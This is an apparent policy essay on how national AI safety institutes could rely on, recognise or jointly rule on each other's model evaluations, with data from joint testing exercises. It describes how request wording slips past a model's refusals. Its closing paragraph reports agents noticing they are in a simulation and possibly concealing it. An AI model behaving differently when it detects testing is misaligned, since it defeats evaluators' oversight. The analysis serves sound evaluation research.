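Britain's medicines regulator has used foreign regulators' assessments since January 2024 through its International Recognition Procedure. A company that already has an approval from the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore can submit the foreign regulator's assessment with its British application. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 days in more complicated ones. It can still ask questions, impose its own conditions or refuse. None of the foreign regulators has to accept a British approval in exchange.

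European regulators have adopted a similar practice alongside their agreement with the FDA. Since October 2025, they have been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States after weighing the risks of each case (GMP Publishing, *EMA*, 2025). They first tested this in a pilot programme.

Reliance suits the present state of AI testing better than a treaty does. Countries with small institutes could use British or American findings at once, focus their own work on what those findings leave out, and stop using them as soon as they lost confidence in them. But a developer gains less certainty than under a treaty, since any country may still ask for more evidence. Reliance can also spread mistakes, just as recognition can. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, most aviation authorities were legally free to ground the plane but left the decision to the FAA.

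A country that relies on a foreign assessment must also be able to read it. British medicines officials can read a long report that explains why the FDA or EMA approved a drug. CAISI publishes no comparable report on most of the models it tests, and a clearance without an explanation gives another institute almost nothing to rely on.

### Recognition in AI law and policy

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets a body from a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of a notified body, an organization that a member state has authorized to certify products. The non-EU body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

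Article 39 does not help with frontier models. The Act does not require a certificate before a developer sells a general-purpose model, so a foreign body would have none to issue. An American laboratory might one day certify a medical device that contains a general-purpose model, but this would not limit the Commission's power to test the model or demand its withdrawal.

The Commission could still rely on foreign work voluntarily, and with so small an evaluation unit it may have to.

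In *Looking Ahead* (March 2025), Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues suggested that the AI Office and UK AISI recognize each other's evaluation results, agree on who tests which systems, use consistent measures and meet regularly to interpret findings. They proposed a memorandum of understanding as a starting point. UK AISI had by then evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, and they singled out British progress on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests as something that could help the AI Office.

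But Thurnherr and colleagues also recommended that each body separately run tests that involve sensitive information or special access to models. Many of the tests for mass-casualty weapons are of this kind, so the British work that would help the AI Office most may be the hardest to share. They also expected the two sides to set different risk thresholds in some areas, and saw value in having both interpret the same results where methods were uncertain. Their proposal amounts to sharing data and dividing some of the work, while each side still makes its own rulings.

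Governments' published agreements do not go even that far. The Technology Prosperity Deal that Britain and the United States signed in September 2025 calls on their institutes to exchange staff and work towards best practices in measuring AI models. The deal is not binding and does not commit either institute to accept the other's results. No known public agreement from 2025 or 2026 does so.

An AI agreement like the 1998 one would also be awkward for CAISI, which would have to test American models against European rules despite its duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. OSHA resisted even without such a duty. An agreement to exchange data would be easier for CAISI, because it could report what a model did and leave the legal conclusion to Brussels.

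California has adopted a form of reliance within the United States. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow a designated federal standard satisfies the state's reporting duty as long as it does so. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates California's law. The state can revoke the designation.

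This design is sensible because California gives up a duplicate procedure but keeps the power to enforce. It applies only to incident reporting, though, and does not make a CAISI test count as proof that a model is safe. The idea may still spread, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

### Conditions that AI testing does not yet meet

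The older agreements worked when regulators had good reasons to trust foreign testers and could limit the damage if that trust proved wrong. AI testing lacks most of what made this possible:

- Institutes have few agreed test methods. Even NIST's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft.
- Nobody has established that the important tests give similar results when different institutes run them.
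- No outside body regularly inspects the institutes, as the OECD inspects national monitoring programmes. If private laboratories join in, someone will also have to stop them from competing for business by being lenient.
- Countries have not agreed what counts as crossing a threshold. CAISI could hardly certify that a model raises no "serious and substantiated concern" under European law when the Commission itself has yet to apply the phrase in a public case.
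- Models change faster than factories do. A developer can add a tool or weaken a filter in a day, so each result would have to specify the version, safeguards and tools that it covers, and would need an expiry date.
- Institutes do not have equal or secure access. Other countries could not depend on UK AISI's results if a request from the White House could again keep it from testing American models before release.
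- Most countries cannot easily correct a mistake. If Britain accepted a foreign clearance and the model then proved dangerous, UK AISI could warn the public but could not order the developer to withdraw it.

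## The case for a joint or international evaluator

Some of the missing conditions, such as agreed test methods and regular inspection of the institutes, would need a common body. Supporters of a joint or international evaluator would also let that body rule on the models. They argue that no state should clear or halt a model alone when the harm can cross borders, because that state's mistakes would harm people elsewhere.

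A joint evaluator would also have to explain why findings conflict. Neither home-country rule nor separate national rulings require this. In the example of the three institutes, it would compare the teams' prompts, tools and hours of work to find out why only one raised an alarm.

A joint evaluator's mistake would apply everywhere, whereas under separate rulings, if one evaluator misses a danger, others can still keep their markets closed. A joint evaluator makes sense only if comparing the evidence prevents more errors than the loss of independent rulings causes. Nobody has tried one for AI, so there is no direct evidence on whether it would.

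### The International Network

The closest existing body to a joint evaluator is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of a summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU issued a statement of intent on 21 May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that November. Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

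The Network took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* presents the new name as a sign that members now prioritize measurement. The American government describes its aims more politically. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI also promises to keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Other members presumably advocate for their own countries' interests too, but few say so as openly.

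Members met in San Diego that December and planned to meet again at a summit in India in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met in Seoul in the summer, around the time they completed their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarizes papers by individual members. In one, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it.

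The Network has no power to rule on a model and has published no procedure for disputed findings. If two members disagreed about a model, they could discuss their methods at the next meeting, but neither would have to change its view, and no developer would have to wait for them to agree.

### A joint panel of national institutes

Governments could turn the Network, or part of it, into a panel that issues rulings. Each institute would test the model as it does now and send the panel its results. If the results conflicted, staff from the institutes that disagreed would repeat the test together. The panel would then publish one ruling with reasons, decided by an agreed voting rule if its members still disagreed. The international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification did something similar, but it met only after both crashes.

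A panel's membership would affect how well it worked. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups of countries for writing standards, and a panel that ruled on models would face much the same choice.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
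| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad range of countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

The paper leaves safety thresholds to the Seoul signatories because thresholds reflect how much risk a society will accept, and like-minded countries can agree on that more easily. Other countries might reject the thresholds for the same reason. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticizes proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on these grounds. It recommends that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

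The small group is still the better choice for the three institutes. A ruling on a disputed biology test depends on people who can run and criticize such tests, and most of them work in a few countries. But the home country of most leading developers would sit on the panel and vote on its own companies' models. If it recused itself in those cases, the panel would lose many of its specialists.

### A standing international agency

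An agency with its own testers would depend less on national institutes. It would treat their findings as evidence, run the disputed test itself and issue a ruling. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

An AI agency would lack much of what the IAEA has. The IAEA can measure plutonium, and it treats 8 kilograms as the agreed amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. AI evaluators have no such figure for how much a model helps a novice.

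The politics would also be harder than for nuclear inspections. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. They have no similar shared interest in AI, and each might use inspections to learn about its rivals' best companies. Most nuclear inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers themselves.

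The IAEA also cannot punish a violation. It refers the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The leading AI developers are nearly all American or Chinese, so an AI agency that relied on the Council could enforce a ruling against a developer only if that developer's home government allowed it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed a system that would keep foreign inspectors away from the most advanced developers. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify the countries that adopted and enforced them. National regulators would still oversee the developers. In the paper's example, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. Large data centres would also need licences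 and could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

Trade restrictions would enforce the scheme. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and they could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. To get its own certificate, a country might have to write these restrictions into its law. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this scheme the penalties would apply unless governments acted to stop them.

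Parts of this have precedents. The FAA checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator falls short. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

The design would do little for the three institutes. The third institute could complain that the home regulator had tested the model carelessly, and the organization could review that regulator. But if the regulator had followed the standards, its clearance would stand, even if the third institute was right. Certification can identify a country with weak regulation, but it is much less likely to catch a capable regulator's mistake about a single product, such as the FAA's over the 737 MAX.

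Threats against the United States, the largest AI power, would also be hard to believe. Banning every product that American AI had helped to make would cost the importing countries a great deal, and they might prefer to weaken the standards. The United States would probably not qualify for a certificate now, because the proposal assumes that the leading countries have licensing or something close to it, and the June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence.

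The proposal is more useful to countries without an institute. The organization would monitor a country's developers at its government's request, and the government would keep the power to penalize them. The country could then offer other governments some assurance without recruiting scarce specialists of its own.

### The appeal to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting that *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted a fast system for reporting incidents and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities.

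Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and systems for states to assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their promises. In Xinhua's account, neither man asked for an international body that could clear or halt a model. Common standards would make findings easier to compare, but each government could still draw its own conclusions.

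The United States objected to international control. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, as saying that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also reports his warning that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At the Council a year earlier, he had also rejected "centralized control" by international bodies, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

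CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan. According to the plan, many international efforts promote burdensome rules and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. The administration would rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology. If that succeeds, Washington will have little reason to give a joint body any authority over the companies that supply the technology.

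France and Britain were more open to common rules. France's foreign minister urged countries to write them within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Russia's representative, however, wanted each state to decide its own controls. Two permanent Council members therefore opposed international control at the meeting, and either could veto a binding resolution.

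The United States objects to letting an international body decide what follows from a test result, but its refusal still leaves some room for common measurement. CAISI remains in the Network and contributes to its guidance, so Washington does not object to agreeing on how to run the test.

### What the United States and China can share

The Chinese ambassador told the Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against exclusive technological blocs. China and the United States have since made some progress with each other, but very little of it concerns testing.

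AI was first on the agenda at a meeting between the leaders of the United States and China in 2023. Officials from both countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026 the United States announced a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

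Neither country is known to have agreed to test models jointly or to accept the other's findings. The incident channel could carry a warning about a model that had already caused trouble, but it would not oblige either government to act on a test result before release.

Research on cooperation between rivals suggests why they might take up joint testing late. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of safety work. For each, they asked whether cooperation might speed up dangerous AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a rival do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judged cooperation harder on evaluations and infrastructure than on written protocols and verification methods.

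Joint verification is easier than joint evaluation because it can confirm a specific claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, which limited what they could see. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a training run used. An evaluation is meant to discover things nobody yet knows about a model. A joint test for biological or cyber abilities could show a rival how to draw out those abilities, or which weaknesses a country fears most in its own infrastructure.

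Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid joint evaluations. Their analysis points to a modest first step: the United States and China would agree on what counts as an incident or an unacceptable level of risk, and each would test its own developers' models. Researchers are also developing audits whose reported results outsiders can verify. If these become reliable, one country could check, without taking part in the test, that the other had run an agreed test and reported the results honestly, though it would still have to trust that the test was hard enough.

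### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Countries could avoid some disputes by choosing a measure that leaves little to the tester's judgement. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that none pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

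Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the passage has *N* pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Lower scores mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten would score 10, and one that gave each a probability of one in two would score 2. Companies divide text into pieces of different lengths, so a fair comparison would need a common unit, such as the score per character.

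This method would suit a joint evaluator because two institutes using the same model, passage and settings should get nearly the same number. Neither would need to design a laboratory task or decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. The institutes could keep the passages secret and replace them regularly.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could submit a version that predicts the test passages badly but is just as useful for other work. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.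 This training can greatly improve a model's ability to act without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

Even an accurate perplexity score would not settle the dispute between the three institutes, because two models could predict general text equally well although one had learned far more about pathogens. Perplexity might help governments decide which models need close testing, much as compute thresholds do now, but someone would still have to judge whether a model gives real help in making a weapon.

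### Secrecy, delay and enforcement

A panel cannot resolve a disagreement about a test that most of its members are not allowed to see. In a paper for the Network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets. Those are the materials a panel would need most in a dispute over a weapons threshold.

The IAEA had a similar problem with intelligence from governments. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general privately, and the agency kept its own means of checking what they said. An AI panel could likewise let a few cleared specialists from the disagreeing institutes examine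 the disputed test and report to the rest. Trager and colleagues expect such procedures to ease the problem but not fully solve it.

Delay is a fair objection to a body that has to write its standards first. The International Organization for Standardization typically revises a standard every five years, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A panel of existing institutes could start with the tests they already run and set itself a deadline of a few weeks. But it would need a rule on whether the developer can release the model before the panel finishes. Making the developer wait would let a member stall a competitor's product by raising doubts, while allowing the release could put the model in users' hands before the evaluation is complete.

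Enforcement is the harder problem, because a joint body would have no police or courts of its own. It could stop an American training run only if the US government enforced its ruling, and the US government has refused to give an international body that kind of authority. Without American consent, the other members could still jointly close their markets to a model. Losing access to the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together would cost a developer far more than losing any one of them, so a joint refusal might persuade it to change the model for everyone, unless it never planned to sell that model.

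## Do institutes that test the same model reach the same findings?

All five answers depend on how often competent institutes disagree about the same model. If their findings nearly always matched, it would matter little whose ruling counted, and mutual recognition would save work with almost no downside. But if they often differ, someone has to decide which measurement to believe.

Direct evidence is limited. Institutes that ran the same public test on the same model have obtained scores more than nine points apart, mostly for mundane technical reasons. No known public comparison covers the tests that matter most, such as tests of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

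### The Network's joint exercises

The International Network has run three joint exercises to learn why results differ. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed each member's role in them and found no other joint exercises with published results as of November 2026. The models tested are now old, so their scores are of interest mainly for how they differ between testers.

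| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed open and closed models |
| Who ran the main tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore (languages), Britain (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); Britain, the EU and Australia (cyber) |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking challenges | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking challenges |
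| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | Ten | Nine, in the fraud and leak tests |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | An AI judge and human graders for the language tests | Two AI judges and human graders for fraud and leaks |

The November 2024 exercise gives the clearest comparison. Three institutes tested the same model on the same maths problems and the same reading test, which included questions with no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, in per cent:

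| Institute | Maths, at first | Maths, after debugging | Reading | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with the model told to reason in writing |

On maths, Singapore and the United States gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code, read one another's logs, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way their software picked the final answer out of the text. After they corrected both, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

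Debugging could not remove the gap on the reading test, which arose because the American team had spent extra time refining its instructions to get a better score. Neither score was a mistake, since the American team measured what the model does with some help and the British team measured what it does with very little. The institutes therefore reported a range of results for different instructions, which is sensible for research but would leave a regulator unsure which number to compare with a threshold.

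Comparing logs revealed why the findings conflicted, which supports one argument for a joint evaluator. But the exercise used public tests of school maths and reading, without the secrecy that surrounds tests for biological weapons.

In February 2025 the Network tested models in different languages. Singapore gave two models about 700 prompts each in most languages, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model graded whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language then graded the same answers. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English. The human and AI grades differed most noticeably in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

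*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders also occasionally changed their minds when they reread the same prompt. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarizes the exercise but doesn't give scores for those repeats. In the cyber part, members agreed on the instructions beforehand and Britain ran the tests, making ten attempts at each task. This arrangement saved time afterwards but left little chance to see whether institutes working separately would agree.

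The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two hacking benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. They started from a common set-up, and then each changed different settings. The exercise therefore shows more about how settings affect results than about whether different institutes reach the same findings.

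The nine members that took part in July did not produce nine independent findings. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya's institute running a model, though it wrote new fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili. They describe the AI Office as running tests that others had designed. If a test fails to detect a danger, every institute that uses it will miss that danger, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

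### How the set-up changes a finding

Elicitation had the largest effect in the reading test, but more elaborate instructions do not always help. In the July 2025 hacking tests, extra directions to reason step by step made no significant difference overall. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, the better of the two models succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench. Two institutes that claimed to measure "hacking ability" could therefore reach very different findings by choosing different tasks.

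The token budget limits how much text an agent can read and write during a task (a token is a word or piece of a word). Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model that kept reaching the limit was mostly repeating itself. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that this may not hold for stronger models, which could make better use of the extra tokens. An institute with a small computing budget might therefore get the same results as an institute with a larger one when testing a weak model, but miss abilities in a strong model.

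Tools can matter in the same way. When the testers removed one of an agent's two main tools for running code, the agent usually worked around the loss by using the other, but its success rate fell somewhat and its token use rose many times over. With a smaller token budget, it might have run out before completing the workaround.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not reach a file on the internet, though a person with an ordinary browser could, and both models failed all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The agents could still have solved some of those tasks another way, but an institute that never read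 its logs would have blamed the models for all of these failures.

A summary can misreport a correct result. According to Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's summary attributes the decline to Model F, apparently because someone swapped the labels. If two governments had published these accounts separately, they would have seemed to disagree about both models.

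The choice of grader can change the result even when the model behaves the same way. In the fraud and leak tests, two AI judges disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and for most languages they were more lenient. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for more information. Human graders counted this as unsafe because the agent had partly complied, while an AI judge sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. An institute using only the AI judges would usually have rated the agent safer than one using human graders.

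Access to a version with fewer safeguards can affect findings more than any of these choices. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested American models' abilities with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, though the models were still trained to refuse some requests. An institute limited to the public version might record a refusal where CAISI recorded a working attack.

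Wording can also affect whether safeguards appear to work. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. Two institutes could therefore disagree about whether the model has strong safeguards if one tested it with openly malicious requests and the other with tasks like these.

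### One model, two pass rates

Suppose two institutes give one model the same 50 hacking tasks. The model always solves 10 of them, never solves another 20, and has a one-in-ten chance of solving each of the remaining 20 on any attempt.

The first institute allows one attempt per task, so it can expect the 10 easy successes and about two lucky ones. That is a pass rate of about 12 out of 50, or 24 per cent.

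The second institute allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, this is about 65 per cent. The second institute can expect the model to pass 13 of the 20 uncertain tasks as well as the 10 easy ones, for a pass rate of 23 out of 50, or 46 per cent. If the threshold were 40 per cent, the first institute would clear the model and the second would report that it had crossed the threshold.

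Yet their evidence would not conflict, because the second institute would also get about 24 per cent if it averaged its ten attempts instead. Which figure is more relevant depends on the danger being assessed. A hacker can often retry easily and see at once whether an attack has worked, so ten attempts may be realistic or even too few. Someone growing a pathogen might lose weeks and scarce materials with each failure, so the result of a single attempt is more relevant.

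Models often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In the July 2025 exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and the other on 39. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty in the average score. But more attempts give a model more chances to solve a hard task at least once, so an institute that needs only a stable average can stop earlier than one looking for rare successes.

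### What the Network advises

The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 addresses many of these problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance for outside evaluators and binds nobody. For comparable results, its main recommendations are:

- Score every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same graders, and check AI judges against people on a sample.
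- Decide whether to keep the instructions identical or adapt them to each model, depending on the purpose of the test.
- Refine the instructions on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. As a starting point, evaluators might use 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for refinement and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test.
- Run several attempts at each task, and report how many there were and how they were combined into one score.
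- Record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on.
- Keep full logs, read them for faults, and report the uncertainty in each score.

Two institutes could follow all of this guidance and still disagree. The Network lets evaluators adapt their instructions to each model when they want to know its full ability, because instructions suited to one model may hide what another can do. The American and British teams could each have defended their 2024 reading scores under that advice. The guidance would make the reason for the gap between the scores easier to find, but it does not specify which score a government should use.

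The document also leaves out the tests most likely to cause a serious dispute. It does not cover studies of how much a model helps people, expert assessments of specialized work, attacks on safeguards, or how to interpret results. It mostly leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guidance. It therefore would not apply to the dispute in the three-institute example. Network members plan to work on agents next.

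Members had set out their common ground in February 2026, in what CAISI (2026) called a "preliminary consensus". They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test in advance, make it repeatable in principle, check its quality and explain its uncertainties. UK AISI listed five questions that remained open:

- Should a test start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm?
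- What should evaluators with limited money and staff do first?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and not only the model inside it?

Institutes cannot tell whether they disagree until they settle the last question, because one may have tested the model and another the product. Individual members have since published their own views on three of the questions, including Singapore's institute on testing whole systems, but these views are not common rules.

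### Models that two governments have tested

Two governments rarely publish results on the same model, but American and British testers have both examined the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. UK AISI used its own set of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's success rate on the hardest tasks as 71.4 per cent, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview.

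CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives results for the same two models on different capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two institutes' findings are therefore compatible, though their scores for GPT-5.5 are so close only by coincidence, because the tasks were different.

The results were very different on CAISI's other hacking test, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 40.7. Even if neither made a mistake, a government that relied on capture-the-flag tasks might have treated the models alike, while one that relied on ExploitBench would have worried much more about Mythos Preview.

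In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published a joint assessment. They concluded that the model's hacking abilities were well below those of the best American models (CAISI, 2026). The assessment gives no separate results for each institute, so readers cannot tell how closely their measurements matched. It also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The institutes do not explain the change in the assessment, but a shift this small would matter only if a threshold lay between the two scores.

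### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Open weights should make findings easier to compare because every institute can test the same model, but each institute still has to decide how to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version that Z.ai appeared to offer its users. It checked the set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores, and cautioned that tests through other hosting services might give different results. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without an answer format that Z.ai recommends.

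The largest published disagreement about a Chinese model is between CAISI and the model's developer, DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) judged it to be about eight months behind. The two agreed on a science test, where CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score. Their overall findings differed because CAISI included other tests, some of them private, on which V4 Pro did much worse. On one private programming test, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

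To combine many tests into one estimate, CAISI uses a method from the study of school exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then compares a Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models. The "eight months" therefore depends on which tasks go into the calculation. No developer can have trained a model on private tasks, but DeepSeek and foreign institutes cannot check them.

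CAISI is also an American agency measuring its country's main competitors. It committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the least flattering ones afterwards, but the list itself could still be biased. Its findings have not all favored American models. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance. In May 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Separate British or Japanese results on the same models would be the best check on bias, and because the weights are open, neither the American nor the Chinese government could easily prevent such tests.

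### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so under those conditions. A failure is less conclusive, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, a faulty tool, or too few tokens or attempts. If the model genuinely succeeds at one institute and fails at two others, the failures therefore do not disprove the success, even if all three institutes were equally careful.

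Two institutes can test the same model and reach different findings by chance. In one test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, another institute making ten attempts would have had about a 35 per cent chance of seeing only failures. That institute could then have reported in good faith that the model could not complete the attack.

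More attempts make a negative finding stronger. If ten independent attempts all fail, a true success rate as high as 26 per cent is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 failures, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. But these figures account only for chance, so if the instructions are bad, 100 failures reveal little more than ten.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the July 2025 fraud tests, some agents stated that they were in a simulation. According to network guidance, a model may detect a test without mentioning it, so testers cannot rule out detection by reading the logs.

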